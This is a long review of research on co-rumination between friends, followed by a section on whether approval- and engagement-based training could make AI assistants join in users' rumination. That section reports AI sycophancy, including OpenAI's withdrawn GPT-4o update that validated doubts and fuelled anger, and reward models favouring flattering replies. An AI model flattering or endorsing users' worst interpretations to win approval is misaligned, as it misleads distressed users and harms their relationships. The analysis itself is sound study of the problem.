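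The researchers analysed the ratings with a state space grid. One axis of the grid shows the discloser's rating and the other shows the responder's, so each half-minute of conversation falls into one cell. As the friends talk, the pair moves from cell to cell. In a four-minute example, Nora and Beth might rate themselves from 1 to 5 like this:

| Half-minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
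| Nora (discloser) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Beth (responder) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If we count 4 and 5 as high, a simplified grid with four cells contains these numbers of half-minutes:

| | Nora low | Nora high |
|---|---|---|
| Beth high | 1 | 4 |
| Beth low | 2 | 1 |

Nora starts and Beth joins in, then both stay high for two minutes, and Beth continues briefly after Nora stops. The four half-minutes in the cell where both are high are consecutive, so the pair is stuck there. If Beth's ratings had come in a different order, the two might have been high together for only one minute in total, and neither friend's average would have changed.

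Pairs who got stuck in high mutual rumination saw each other as more responsive and the problem as more solved, and the disclosers found the responders more supportive. When only the discloser was stuck, she still rated the problem as more solved, but the other benefits were missing. An earlier preprint described one-sided rumination more favourably, as helping disclosers more and responders less. The difference matters more to someone like Nora, who might get much of what she wants from a calm listener, than to Beth, who seems to gain little when only Nora ruminates.

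Simply Psychology's *Why Venting Together Works* reports that the friends' ratings matched only about 25% of the time, and that mutual rumination wasn't associated with a worse mood right after the conversation. The 25% match rate may be weak evidence about friendship, because two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would match 20% of the time.

The article also suggests that a friend who joins in may be better than one who tries to end the conversation, but the study doesn't establish that because nobody assigned these pairs to ruminate together. Very close friends might get absorbed in a problem together and also rate each other highly for reasons unrelated to the rumination. Experiments that compare a listener's validating replies with reframing ones are a better guide to how Beth should answer.

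### Why the two studies differ

The 85 pairs may overlap with the 172. Peters, Tudder and Gresham worked on both studies, and in both, close friends of college age talked for eight minutes. But neither of the experiment's conditions had 85 pairs; they had 90 and 82. Tudder and colleagues stated in 2022 that their data hadn't appeared elsewhere, but the data could have been reused later. Until someone confirms that the samples are separate, it is safer not to count the studies as independent evidence about how responsive friends seem to each other.

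Even if some pairs took part in both, the studies measured different things. Tudder and colleagues asked how stressful and upsetting the conversation was, while the other study's main results concern how solved the problem seemed and how the friends saw each other. Nora can feel sick while she and Beth go through Kate's messages and still finish feeling that they have worked it out. She may also be wrong, because if they settle on the joke about Kate's brother as the explanation, the problem will feel more solved even if the real cause is that Kate's phone is broken.

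The results for mood look more like a real conflict, since instructions to co-ruminate made people more upset and spontaneous mutual rumination apparently didn't. Timing might explain the difference, as people can be upset during a conversation and recover by the end. Sample size might also explain it, because the instructions' effect on upset feelings was equivalent to a correlation of .28, which a study of 85 pairs could quite easily fail to detect.

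Instructed and spontaneous co-rumination also differ in who does it. Friends who talk freely can drop a subject when it starts to hurt, so the pairs who stay with it may be those who find it bearable or useful. In the experiment, the instructions on the card kept all pairs on the subject, including those who would otherwise have changed it. The instructions also called for digging into negative emotions, the part of co-rumination that was associated with symptoms in the 2014 study and with cortisol in Byrd-Craven's. Some friends may go over a problem repeatedly without digging much into negative emotions.

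The experiment is more useful in the dispute over whether co-rumination causes symptoms, because the researchers decided who co-ruminated more. It is good evidence that going over a problem in this way can upset people while they do it. But being slightly more upset for eight minutes is very different from becoming depressed later, and the stress response faded before the conversation ended.

A planned experiment might help connect the two. *From dyadic coping to emotional sharing and multimodal interpersonal synchrony*, a published protocol, describes a comparison of co-rumination with natural sharing. Its hypotheses include that co-rumination may improve people's mood at least as much as natural sharing does, but will change their view of the upsetting event less. If so, Nora would go home comforted but with much the same view of what had upset her, and she and Beth might have the same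 conversation at lunch the next day.

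## Experiments on what the listener says

A reply from Beth might comfort Nora, bring the two of them closer or change how Nora sees Kate's silence. Observers can't easily tell which part of a reply has which effect, because friends usually combine several parts in one reply. Researchers can separate the parts by telling the listener beforehand how to respond.

Suppose Nora says, "She's read it and she still won't answer. She hates me." Beth could validate the feeling ("Nine days of that would get to me too") or endorse Nora's account of events ("Yes, she's obviously done with you"). She could also reframe the events more kindly ("Maybe she's embarrassed about the party"), but that is a guess about Kate, just as the endorsement is.

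### Comfort and reframing after an upsetting film

Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested comfort and reframing separately and together. Each of 89 psychology students brought a guest to the laboratory, usually a friend but sometimes a partner or sibling. The guests, who were about 20 years old on average, each watched a nine-and-a-half-minute video alone. It contained testimony from two teenage girls about forced prostitution in their childhood, footage of cruelty to animals at livestock markets, and scenes from Nazi concentration camps.

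Meanwhile, the student read instructions for a five-to-ten-minute conversation. The researchers had randomly assigned each pair to one of four versions. Comforting listeners showed empathy and sympathy, while neutral listeners stayed detached. Half of each group also offered a positive view of the video, and the other half gave no opinion. All listeners asked the same basic questions, such as which part was the most shocking. Two days later, 81 of the guests came back, watched the video again and answered most of the same questionnaires.

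| Average score | Comfort and reframing | Comfort only | Reframing only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset after the conversation (1–10) | 6.50 | 7.55 | 5.82 | 6.65 |
| Upset after the second viewing (1–10) | 6.09 | 7.15 | 5.30 | 7.02 |
| Closeness to the listener after the conversation (1–7) | 6.43 | 6.50 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
| Loneliness after the conversation (20–100) | 29.78 | 31.45 | 35.05 | 35.13 |
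| Benefit of the conversation, rated two days later (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.23 | 3.70 |

Reframing made people less upset on both days. After the second viewing, guests whose listener had reframed the video had an average upset score of 5.70, against 7.08 for the others. If scores follow a bell curve, a random guest from the reframing group would be less upset than one from the other group about 66% of the time. Reframing also gave people a more favourable view of human nature on both days, so it changed how they saw the video's subject.

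Comfort made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but it didn't make them less upset. Right after the conversation, people who were comforted were more upset than the rest (7.01 against 6.23). That difference was only just statistically significant, and the difference on a broader measure of negative feelings was not significant.

Nils and Rimé take these results as evidence against the popular belief in venting. But all 89 guests talked about the video, so the experiment compares kinds of listener and can't show whether talking is better than keeping quiet. An earlier experiment by Lepore and co-workers, which Nils and Rimé describe, did include people who kept quiet. After an upsetting film, some participants talked to a listener who challenged their view of it, some to a listener who validated it, some talked alone, and some didn't talk. Only those with the challenging listener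 recovered better than those who didn't talk. (This doesn't establish that challenging beat validating, since one group can differ significantly from a third when another doesn't, even if the two are close together.)

The 2012 result is also hard to apply to Nora because the reframing listeners had good news to give. According to their instructions, the footage had contributed to tougher laws on sex tourism, the closure of the livestock markets and the trials at Nuremberg. Some of the effect may come from learning these facts, and Beth has no comparable facts about Kate. The video was about strangers, and Nora may be much less willing to accept a cheerful interpretation of her own friendship. She'd be right to resist it if Kate really has dropped her.

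### Why people keep seeking comfort

According to Rimé, an upsetting event may keep coming to mind because it blocked a goal, contradicted something the person believed about the world, or left them with an interpretation that upsets them whenever they think of it. All of these apply to Nora. She wants Kate's friendship, she used to assume that friends don't vanish without a word, and she interprets Kate's silence as hatred. Beth's sympathy doesn't change any of this, so on Rimé's account Nora's relief fades within hours, and her distress and her wish to talk to Beth return.

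People go back to the same kind of conversation because they readily mistake relief for recovery. Two days after the experiment, comforted guests tended to rate the conversation as more beneficial than other guests did, though the difference was only marginally significant. The rating covered whether the conversation had reduced their negative feelings and given them a different perspective, but comfort had done neither. Guests who received only comfort were the most upset group at the second viewing, yet they rated the conversation slightly higher than guests who received only reframing, the least upset group. That difference in ratings is too small to rely on, but ratings like these are still a poor measure of recovery, which matters for any assistant that learns from them.

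Rimé also thinks that reframing is rare soon after an upsetting event, when people most want to talk but tend to hold on to their first interpretation. Listeners adapt to this. The more intense the event, the more they touch and console the person and the less they discuss what happened.

The account is weakest in its prediction that comforted guests would feel better for a while. In the only mood ratings taken right after the conversation, they reported slightly more distress than the others. They did feel closer to the listener. Nils and Rimé report that this social benefit had disappeared two days later, which is true of closeness. The difference in loneliness was no longer significant either, but it had shrunk only from about 4.5 points to 3.4, so the study might have been too small to detect a lasting benefit.

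People may talk about their troubles mainly for closeness, without being mistaken about anything. Zech, Rimé and Nils (2004), in *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects*, had already asked why people talk about bad experiences when doing so brings the emotions back. Rauers and Riediger (2022), in *Ease of mind or ties that bind*, tested the closeness explanation with 100 couples, who reported on daily hassles, their mood and their relationship on an average of 87 occasions. Telling a partner about a hassle had both good and bad effects on mood, but predicted closeness. If Nora wants closeness, she may already know that Beth can't fix the problem with Kate, and nobody would need to correct her.

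Vuijk and Norrgren combine the two explanations in their account of co-rumination among girls. Talking raises the girls' distress, but it also brings reassurance that they notice and learn to expect, while the uncertainty that started the conversation remains. They call this a "relief-without-resolution loop". Nora's problem fits this pattern unusually well, because the only person who can end the uncertainty is Kate, who isn't in the conversation.

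### Recounting an event or stepping back from it

A listener can also change how someone sees a problem without supplying a new interpretation. *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2020) tested this in online chats. The researchers cued some participants to recount the emotional details of a bad experience and others to reconstrue it, or look at it from a broader perspective. The second group had less negative feeling afterwards and a greater sense of closure.

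Recounting resembles what keeps friends co-ruminating. Beth cues Nora to recount when she asks what exactly was cold about Kate's last text. She could cue Nora to reconstrue by asking how the nine days will look at the end of the summer, or what Nora would tell a cousin in the same position. Either question continues the conversation and shows interest, so Beth wouldn't have to choose between being a good listener and changing the subject. She also wouldn't have to guess at Kate's motives, as she does when she suggests that Kate is embarrassed.

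Participants who reconstrued their experience used "you" more often to mean people in general, as Nora would if she said "you can't make someone text back". The researchers think this wording helps people step back from an event. People could also use it because they have already stepped back, since a calmer person may find it easier to generalize.

The comparison between the chats doesn't show whether reconstruing made people feel better or recounting made them feel worse. That hardly matters for Beth, because she will ask Nora something in any case, and people felt better after reconstruing than after recounting. A sense of closure isn't always a good sign, though, because Nora shouldn't feel finished with the matter if Kate is waiting for an apology.

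### What people ask for

Nils and Rimé note that when people explain why they told someone about a bad experience, they usually mention support, validation or consolation, and rarely a wish to see the event differently. It is less clear when people also want help interpreting the event, and this may depend on the emotion, since someone who is worried could have more use for another view than someone who is grieving. *Sense or sensibility* (2018) examined how people evaluate comfort and cognitive support in response to different negative emotions. Like Rimé, it starts from the idea that comfort eases distress for a time, while cognitive support may do more for recovery.

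In *The dynamics of interpersonal emotion regulation*, Pauw, Sauter and colleagues studied live eight-minute conversations to see what support people get, not just what they say they would like. They tested whether the support people seek shapes the support listeners give, and whether people with stronger emotions want more comfort and less help with how they interpret the situation. They conclude in the title that people elicit support that is "desired (but not necessarily helpful)".

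Pauw and colleagues also hypothesized that listeners who read the other person's feelings more accurately would give support that better matches what that person wants. If so, perceptive friends could be more prone to co-rumination than less perceptive ones. On the first evening, for example, Beth would notice that Nora didn't want a different view of Kate and would ask to hear the last message again, while a less perceptive friend might miss this and offer a different view.

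Beth still has reason to consider what Nora wants. A reply that Nora resents is unlikely to change her mind, and comfort that makes her less lonely is valuable even if it doesn't change her mind. *Support provision in a digitalized world* (Pauw, 2023) reviews research on sharing problems face to face, online and with virtual agents. It concludes that the effects on people's emotions and relationships depend on how responsive the listener is, whatever the channel.

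### Validating first

The 2012 experiment included more validation than its condition labels suggest. Nils and Rimé instructed every reframing listener, including the emotionally detached ones, to insist first that the guest's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate", and then to turn to how the guest could overcome them by considering the good the footage had done. Telling people that their feelings are normal is validation, even in a flat voice. The experiment therefore didn't test reframing without validation, and its best results came from listeners who were supposed to do both.

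The comforting listeners who didn't reframe also differed from a co-ruminating friend because they were told not to give any opinion about what the guest said. They could say that the cruelty must have been hard to watch, but not that people are rotten. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of validation without endorsement. It doesn't show what happens when a listener endorses the speaker's worst interpretation, as Beth does when she agrees that the summer trip is probably off.

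If warmth makes people more willing to accept a new view, reframing should have worked better when it came with comfort. At the second viewing, reframing lowered upset scores by 1.06 points among comforted guests and 1.72 points among the others. This 0.66-point difference is the opposite of what that idea predicts, but the published standard deviations give it a margin of error of about two points in either direction. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether warmth helps or hinders reframing. Reframing didn't make guests feel less close to the listener. Immediately afterwards, people who received both comfort and reframing were about as upset as those who received neither.

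Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort may be better just after an event and reframing better later, when people are more open to it. Their experiment doesn't support such a long wait, since the listeners reframed the video within minutes and it worked. But a video may be easier to reconsider than the loss of a friend. For Beth, the evidence best supports acknowledging that nine days of silence hurts and then, in the same conversation, helping Nora look at it differently. The evidence is stronger for combining the two replies than for putting them in that order, because the researchers didn't compare validating first with validating last. They could test this by giving one group both replies in one order, a second group the same replies in reverse, and a third group only the reframing.

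Such a test should also include an invalidating reply, such as "You're overreacting." The neutral listeners in the 2012 experiment were detached, but they weren't told to dismiss anyone's feelings. Lepore's challenging listener, in an article whose title begins "It's not that bad", came closer to doing this. The people who were challenged recovered well, but they were discussing a film. If Beth says the same about Kate, she rejects Nora's judgment of her own life, and Nora may respond by going through all the evidence that it is that bad. They would then rehash the problem as much as before and also argue about it.

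### A school programme for pairs of friends

Beth might reply better in a laboratory but return to her old habit within days. A Dutch trial tests whether pairs of girls can change the habit over a school year. *Co-Rumination as a Moderator*, by some of the same researchers, recommends in its conclusion that programmes teach adolescents to reappraise and solve problems together while still seeking support from friends.

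The trial's programme, Happy Friends, Positive Minds, relies on mindfulness, which means paying attention to present experience without judging it. According to the protocol, *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, the team planned to recruit 160 pairs of friends aged 13 to 15. At least one girl in each pair had to score a standard deviation or more above average on a short co-rumination questionnaire. The team would randomly assign whole pairs, half to the programme and half to their usual care, because a girl in the programme could hardly avoid sharing it with the friend she co-ruminates with.

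The girls attend 14 weekly online lessons of 30 to 50 minutes and use an app between lessons. They learn to notice when their talk is on "autopilot", record their moods, write about good experiences and choose from 150 activities to do together. Nora and Beth might spend Wednesday baking instead of rereading messages. The girls can still confide in each other, but the programme focuses more on attention and shared activities than on how Beth should answer when Nora brings up Kate.

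The trial doesn't appear to have any published results on co-rumination or symptoms yet, so it offers no evidence on whether girls can change the habit. Its registry record, ISRCTN's *The Happy Friends, Positive Minds cluster randomized controlled trial* (2023), lists a completion date of 31 July 2026 and contains no results, but it was last edited in January 2024.

When results come, the effect on co-rumination will be easier to interpret than the effect on depression. The team planned for the programme to lower co-rumination by one standard deviation and, as a result, depressive feelings by half a standard deviation. The planned drop in depressive feelings looks too large. The protocol describes the association between the two as an effect size of 0.50, which corresponds to a correlation of about .24. Even if co-rumination caused the entire association, lowering it by one standard deviation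 would lower depression by only 0.24 standard deviations, or by 0.13 using the correlation of .128 from the larger meta-analysis.

The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations is roughly

pairs = 2 × (2.8 / d)² × 1.2

where 1.2 allows for friends resembling each other in how depressed they are. For a difference of 0.35 this gives 154 pairs, close to the planned 160. For 0.13 it gives more than 1,100. Controlling for the girls' earlier symptoms would reduce that number, but probably not to 160. The trial could therefore succeed in changing how friends talk and still find no significant effect on depression.

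A clear fall in depression would also be ambiguous. Planning enjoyable activities can improve a girl's mood even if she doesn't co-ruminate less, and the comparison group receives no extra attention. The team plans to test whether changes in co-rumination account for changes in symptoms, but girls who become happier for other reasons may have fewer problems to discuss and so co-ruminate less.

Self-reports may also be misleading, because the lessons include videos explaining co-rumination. Girls who have learned that it is bad for them may report less of it without changing how they talk. The researchers therefore also planned to observe the friends discussing a problem. In December 2023 they made these observations one of three primary outcomes, with reported co-rumination and depressive symptoms.

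The same group has begun a second trial, Girls United, which involves girls aged 10 to 12 and runs until December 2027. ISRCTN (2025) again lists 160 pairs, but a pair qualifies if at least one girl scores above the median, so many participants may not co-ruminate much to begin with. The only primary outcome is how much the girls say they co-ruminate, which can't distinguish girls who talk differently from girls who have learned what to answer.

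## Whether rewards for approval and engagement would produce a co-ruminating assistant

The experiment by Nils and Rimé suggested that people's ratings of a conversation are a poor guide to their recovery. An AI assistant that learns from such ratings could comfort people without helping them, or even co-ruminate with them.

Suppose Nora writes to an assistant about Kate after Beth has gone to bed. The assistant is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast amount of writing. They then use preference-based training to adjust it towards replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. The ratings may come from people who compare two replies or from users who press a thumbs-up button.

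A reply "joins in" if it takes up Nora's distress and her worst reading of events and invites more of both, as Beth does when she asks to hear Kate's last message again. The argument that preference-based training would produce a co-ruminating assistant has four premises:

1. People approve of a reply that joins in as soon as they read it.
2. Developers collect the ratings before any cost of the reply appears.
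3. An assistant that has learned to join in keeps doing so over many turns and visits.
4. Nothing else in training offsets the habit.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Nora writes that Kate has read her message and still won't answer. The assistant might join in ("That's so cold. What exactly did she say last time?") or help her step back ("Nine days of that would hurt anyone. What would you tell a cousin in the same position?"). Suppose raters who see both replies prefer the first reply 60% of the time.

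Developers usually turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, or rewards:

chance that joining in wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Solving for the gap gives ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The number has no meaning by itself, but it is used in training to set how much the assistant changes.

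Training raises the average reward and subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model, so that the assistant doesn't lose its other abilities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a known formula for the best compromise between the two. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of preference-based training.) Each reply's new probability is proportional to

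original probability × e^(reward / penalty weight)

A 60% preference means odds of 1.5 to 1, and a penalty weight of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. If the original model gave the two replies equally often, the odds of joining in become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, which turns the even split into about 98 to 2.

| Penalty weight | Share of replies that join in after training |
|---|---|
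| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Raters who only slightly prefer replies that join in can therefore produce an assistant that nearly always does. The result also depends on the original model. If it joined in only 1% of the time, a weight of 0.1 would raise that to 37%, and if it never did, this kind of training couldn't introduce the habit. The formula assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimization, which real training doesn't have, and the numbers here are invented to show the mechanism.

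### Whether people approve of joining in

The closest evidence is about sycophancy, or excessive agreement or flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. They instructed one version of the assistant to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

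People rated the agreeable version's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also more convinced that they had been right (by about one point on a seven-point scale) and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship (by about half a point).

A 9% difference in quality is close to the invented 60% preference. The published confidence interval implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the agreeable version would give a higher rating than a random user of the other version about 59% of the time.

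The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 includes three experiments with 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder, neither a machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed the effect. The researchers also found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They tested the models in 2025, so the figure describes an older generation.

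The preference for agreement may be weaker than the experiment suggests, because the alternative was an assistant instructed to disapprove. People might prefer agreement to condemnation but be just as happy with a reply that validates their feelings and questions their interpretation. The experiment also recorded only whether people said they would return, and fewer may actually do so.

Agreeing with someone is also different from joining in their rumination. The agreeable version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective, whereas Nora and Beth talk about Kate all evening. A sycophantic assistant could tell Nora that she has done nothing wrong and stop there, while a co-ruminating one would ask what Kate meant by her last text, which it could do without agreeing with Nora. Rose and colleagues found that questions and supportive remarks keep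 friends talking about a problem, so an experiment on joining in would need to vary those.

Reward models, which predict people's ratings, don't consistently favour agreement either. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for only 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Raters can't check a reply to Nora's question against a known answer, so they have less reason to penalize a sympathetic guess, but results from factual questions can't establish how often agreement would score higher in conversations about distress.

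Training can make joining in rarer even if most people prefer it, because the direction of training depends on the average log-odds of winning a comparison. Suppose joining in wins 60% of comparisons with each of nine rival replies but only 1% with a tenth, much wiser reply. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so weak training would make joining in slightly rarer.

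Shapira and colleagues conjecture that assistants become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person already shares the message's assumptions. If they are right, Nora's own thumbs-up would be a worse training signal than a stranger's judgment of the same conversation.

### What a rating misses, and what a later one would catch

Nora can press thumbs-up a second after reading a reply. If the reply later leads to a sleepless night or a quarrel with Kate, a rating given that early can't reflect it.

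Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found some evidence of this in more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used an automated classifier to find conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one common type, the assistant declares a partner "toxic" or writes a complete message for the user to send. The flagged conversations received more thumbs-up than average.

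However, the ratings were well below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values because of the assistant. Some had sent a message it drafted and immediately regretted doing so. This suggests that people may like a script for confronting Kate until they use it. But part of the drop comes from how these conversations were selected, because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify them.

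Asking for ratings later could reverse the direction of training. Suppose that after a week people prefer the reply that joins in only 45% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20, and the same training takes an assistant from joining in half the time to joining in 12% of the time. But if developers averaged the immediate and delayed rewards equally, the assistant would still join in 74% of the time, because the immediate preference is stronger. The delayed rating would need about two thirds of the weight to reverse the direction of training.

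Waiting a week may not change people's preferences. In the Claude data, ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't noticed that it was false. If the assistant wrongly convinces Nora that Kate is punishing her, Nora may still be grateful a week later. Asking Nora how upset she is would be safer than asking how good the conversation was.

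Researchers can measure how people feel days or weeks after talking to a chatbot. The 2026 study *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* tested a chatbot that has people recall a painful belief, offers an interpretation that contradicts it and checks whether the feeling has changed. Seven days after a single session, people who used it were less distressed about their breakup than people who only completed assessments. There was also tentative evidence of a smaller benefit after a month. The comparison group didn't talk to a chatbot, so the study can't show that reframing helps more than co-ruminating.

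A user's distress a week later is a poor reward for a single reply, because other events, such as a text from a friend, might relieve it. It works better for comparing two versions of an assistant before release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in distress, a developer would need answers from about 1,570 users of each version. A popular service could find that many, although the most upset users might be the least likely to answer.

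### Whether the habit lasts

A tendency to join in can lengthen a conversation even if training rewards each reply separately. Suppose Nora says something more about Kate 90% of the time after a reply that joins in and 60% of the time after one that helps her step back. With an even mixture of replies, she continues 75% of the time and makes an average of 3 further remarks. With the 98-to-2 mixture, she continues about 89% of the time and makes an average of more than 8.

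Each remark also becomes part of the text from which the assistant produces its next reply. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes this as half of a feedback loop in which the chatbot's replies strengthen the user's beliefs and the user's messages then shape the replies. According to an earlier preprint by Dohnány and colleagues, memory features and room for longer conversations can carry what the assistant has learned about a user from one visit to the next. For example, Nora might open a new conversation about her homework on Friday, and the assistant might ask about Kate.

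The effect of memory is uncertain. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Memory could also help, because an assistant with a record of Monday's conversation could point out on Wednesday that Kate has sent nothing new.

Raters may also approve less of an assistant that repeats itself. A rater who reads one sympathetic question will probably like it, but a rater who reads the whole conversation may be tired of the subject by the fifteenth. Developers who collect ratings of whole conversations could therefore train an assistant to stop asking. Nora may be a less useful judge of repetition, since she never tired of the subject with Beth.

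### What else in training pushes back

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. This is the best-documented case of approval ratings helping to change how an assistant responds to feelings. By OpenAI's account, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes in the update.

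OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". So, contrary to the argument's last premise, part of the training had been offsetting the tendency, but how well it did so depended on how much weight OpenAI gave it. The company described its assessment as early and didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. It also didn't say how often the model joined in users' distress.

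OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. A small group of users liked the new version, and none of the checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It finished the rollout on a Friday and began reversing it the following Monday. A developer can thus change an assistant's habits for everyone within days, which nobody can do for friends.

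OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help if users come to regret the conversations, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a person can be satisfied for months with a listener who isn't helping.

Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether training discourages replies that might distort a user's judgment. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a standard reward model, trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen reply was of the distorting kind. In the two-reply example, by contrast, choosing the higher-scoring type from just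 six answers would mean that about 98% of the chosen replies joined in.

The reward model was less lopsided than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, which is the best evidence against the argument as a whole. But a neutral reward leaves the model's original habit in place. The prompts also weren't typical of real use, and the automated grader sometimes classified near-identical replies differently.

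Developers could also penalize unwanted replies by lowering their reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with a false belief more common. In the two-reply example, the analogous penalty would equal the reward gap, so subtracting 0.41 from the reward for every reply that joins in would restore the even split. Those replies are hard to detect, however. "What exactly did she say last time?" contains no agreement or flattery, and it is a good question when Nora first brings up Kate. Recognizing it as unwanted requires checking the rest of the conversation, where Nora has already answered it four times.

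Written rules for how a model should behave might also offset the effect of these rewards. Developers now often train models on artificial examples they generate from such rules, according to Sharma and colleagues, although human feedback remains central. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, so having a rule wasn't enough. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but hadn't made it part of its pre-release checks. After the update, it promised to test for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release, and give deeply personal advice more weight in its safety work.

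These commitments address flattery and dependence more clearly than co-rumination. An assistant could follow a rule against flattery and still help Nora list eleven reasons why Kate might be angry. A rule against co-rumination would have to cover what the assistant does when a user raises the same problem again with no new facts.

### Approval and engagement are different targets

Approval is how much a person likes a reply or a conversation. Engagement is how long she stays, how much she writes and whether she returns. The two often rise together, but they can favour different replies. In this invented example, the assistant either helps Nora plan what to say to Kate on Thursday or joins in:

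| | Plan for Thursday | Joining in |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 90% | 80% |
| Messages Nora sends that evening | 6 | 25 |
| Chance that she brings it up again the next day | 20% | 70% |

Training on approval would favour the plan, but it could also produce a sycophantic assistant that tells Nora that Kate is surely just busy, which might end the conversation. Training on engagement would favour joining in the rumination, because it rewards leaving the problem open. The assistant wouldn't need to be pleasant as long as Nora kept writing.

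Developers may not actually train on engagement. OpenAI looked at usage patterns as well as thumbs ratings when it tested new versions on small groups of users, but a company can use a measure to approve a release without rewarding each reply for it. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. The incentive probably depends on how a company earns money. A company that sells advertising gains from Nora's 25 messages, while one that charges a flat monthly fee pays to answer them and gains only if she stays subscribed.

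The incentive to keep users engaged should be strongest for companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Dohnány and colleagues describe these apps as explicitly designed to substitute for human company, so long conversations are the product. They use the term "companionship-reinforcing behaviours" for habits, including sycophancy, that encourage users to treat a chatbot as a companion. This is a reason to expect more co-rumination on such apps, but the habits could come from training on approval, or from users asking for them, even without a reward for engagement.

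Tests of companion chatbots may also encourage them to join in a user's rumination. *CompanionBench* (2026), a set of tests for emotional companionship, includes a criterion for how well a chatbot validates feelings. A chatbot gets credit for validating before it offers advice or reframing, and a low score for a "premature silver lining". Validating first is sensible, since the reframing listeners in the experiment by Nils and Rimé also did so. But a reply that voices what the user left unsaid scores higher than one that accurately reflects the emotion she expressed. Telling Nora "You're afraid she's told the others" might make her feel deeply understood, but it might also give her something new to fear.

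*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, separates emotional validation from agreement with a user's beliefs. But its instructions count "Sounds like his priorities are elsewhere", a reply to a complaint about a partner, as emotional validation, even though the reply also endorses an explanation for the partner's behavior. A developer who rewarded everything in the validation category would reward guesses about absent people along with sympathy.

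### An assistant compared with a friend

Unlike Beth, who has her own lost friendship to talk about, an assistant has no troubles of its own. It doesn't tire, lose patience or go to bed, so Nora can talk to it whenever she wakes up. Dohnány and colleagues add that users don't risk rejection by a chatbot or have to negotiate its needs, and that if they dislike its manner, they can give it new instructions or start again.

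A conversation with an assistant therefore lacks many of the things that end a conversation between friends. Beth's yawn at half past ten helps, though she doesn't intend it to. Talking about her own problems can also help, because Nora has to stop thinking about Kate for a while. But Beth's problems also add to the co-rumination, as her story about her own worst month did. An assistant can't add a bad month of its own, but it can easily supply ten stories of friendships that ended in silence.

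Beth also knows Kate, and may have seen her laughing with the others on Tuesday or heard that her phone is broken. The assistant has only Nora's account, so its guesses about Kate are even less reliable than Beth's, though they may be worded more confidently.

Co-rumination is by definition between two people, so Nora can't co-ruminate with an assistant. "Rumination with help" is more accurate in one respect, because only Nora has a problem and can feel worse or lose sleep over it. But it makes the assistant sound as passive as a diary, when it can ask her what was cold about Kate's last text. An assistant can contribute to four of the five characteristics in Rose's definition. The other is dwelling on negative feelings, and although the assistant has none of its own to dwell on, it can keep Nora dwelling on hers.

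This difference determines which findings about friends might apply to assistants. Those about disclosers, such as the extra distress that Tudder and colleagues measured, are the most relevant. The findings about responders don't apply when the responder is a program, and neither does the spread of depression between friends, at least from Nora to the listener.

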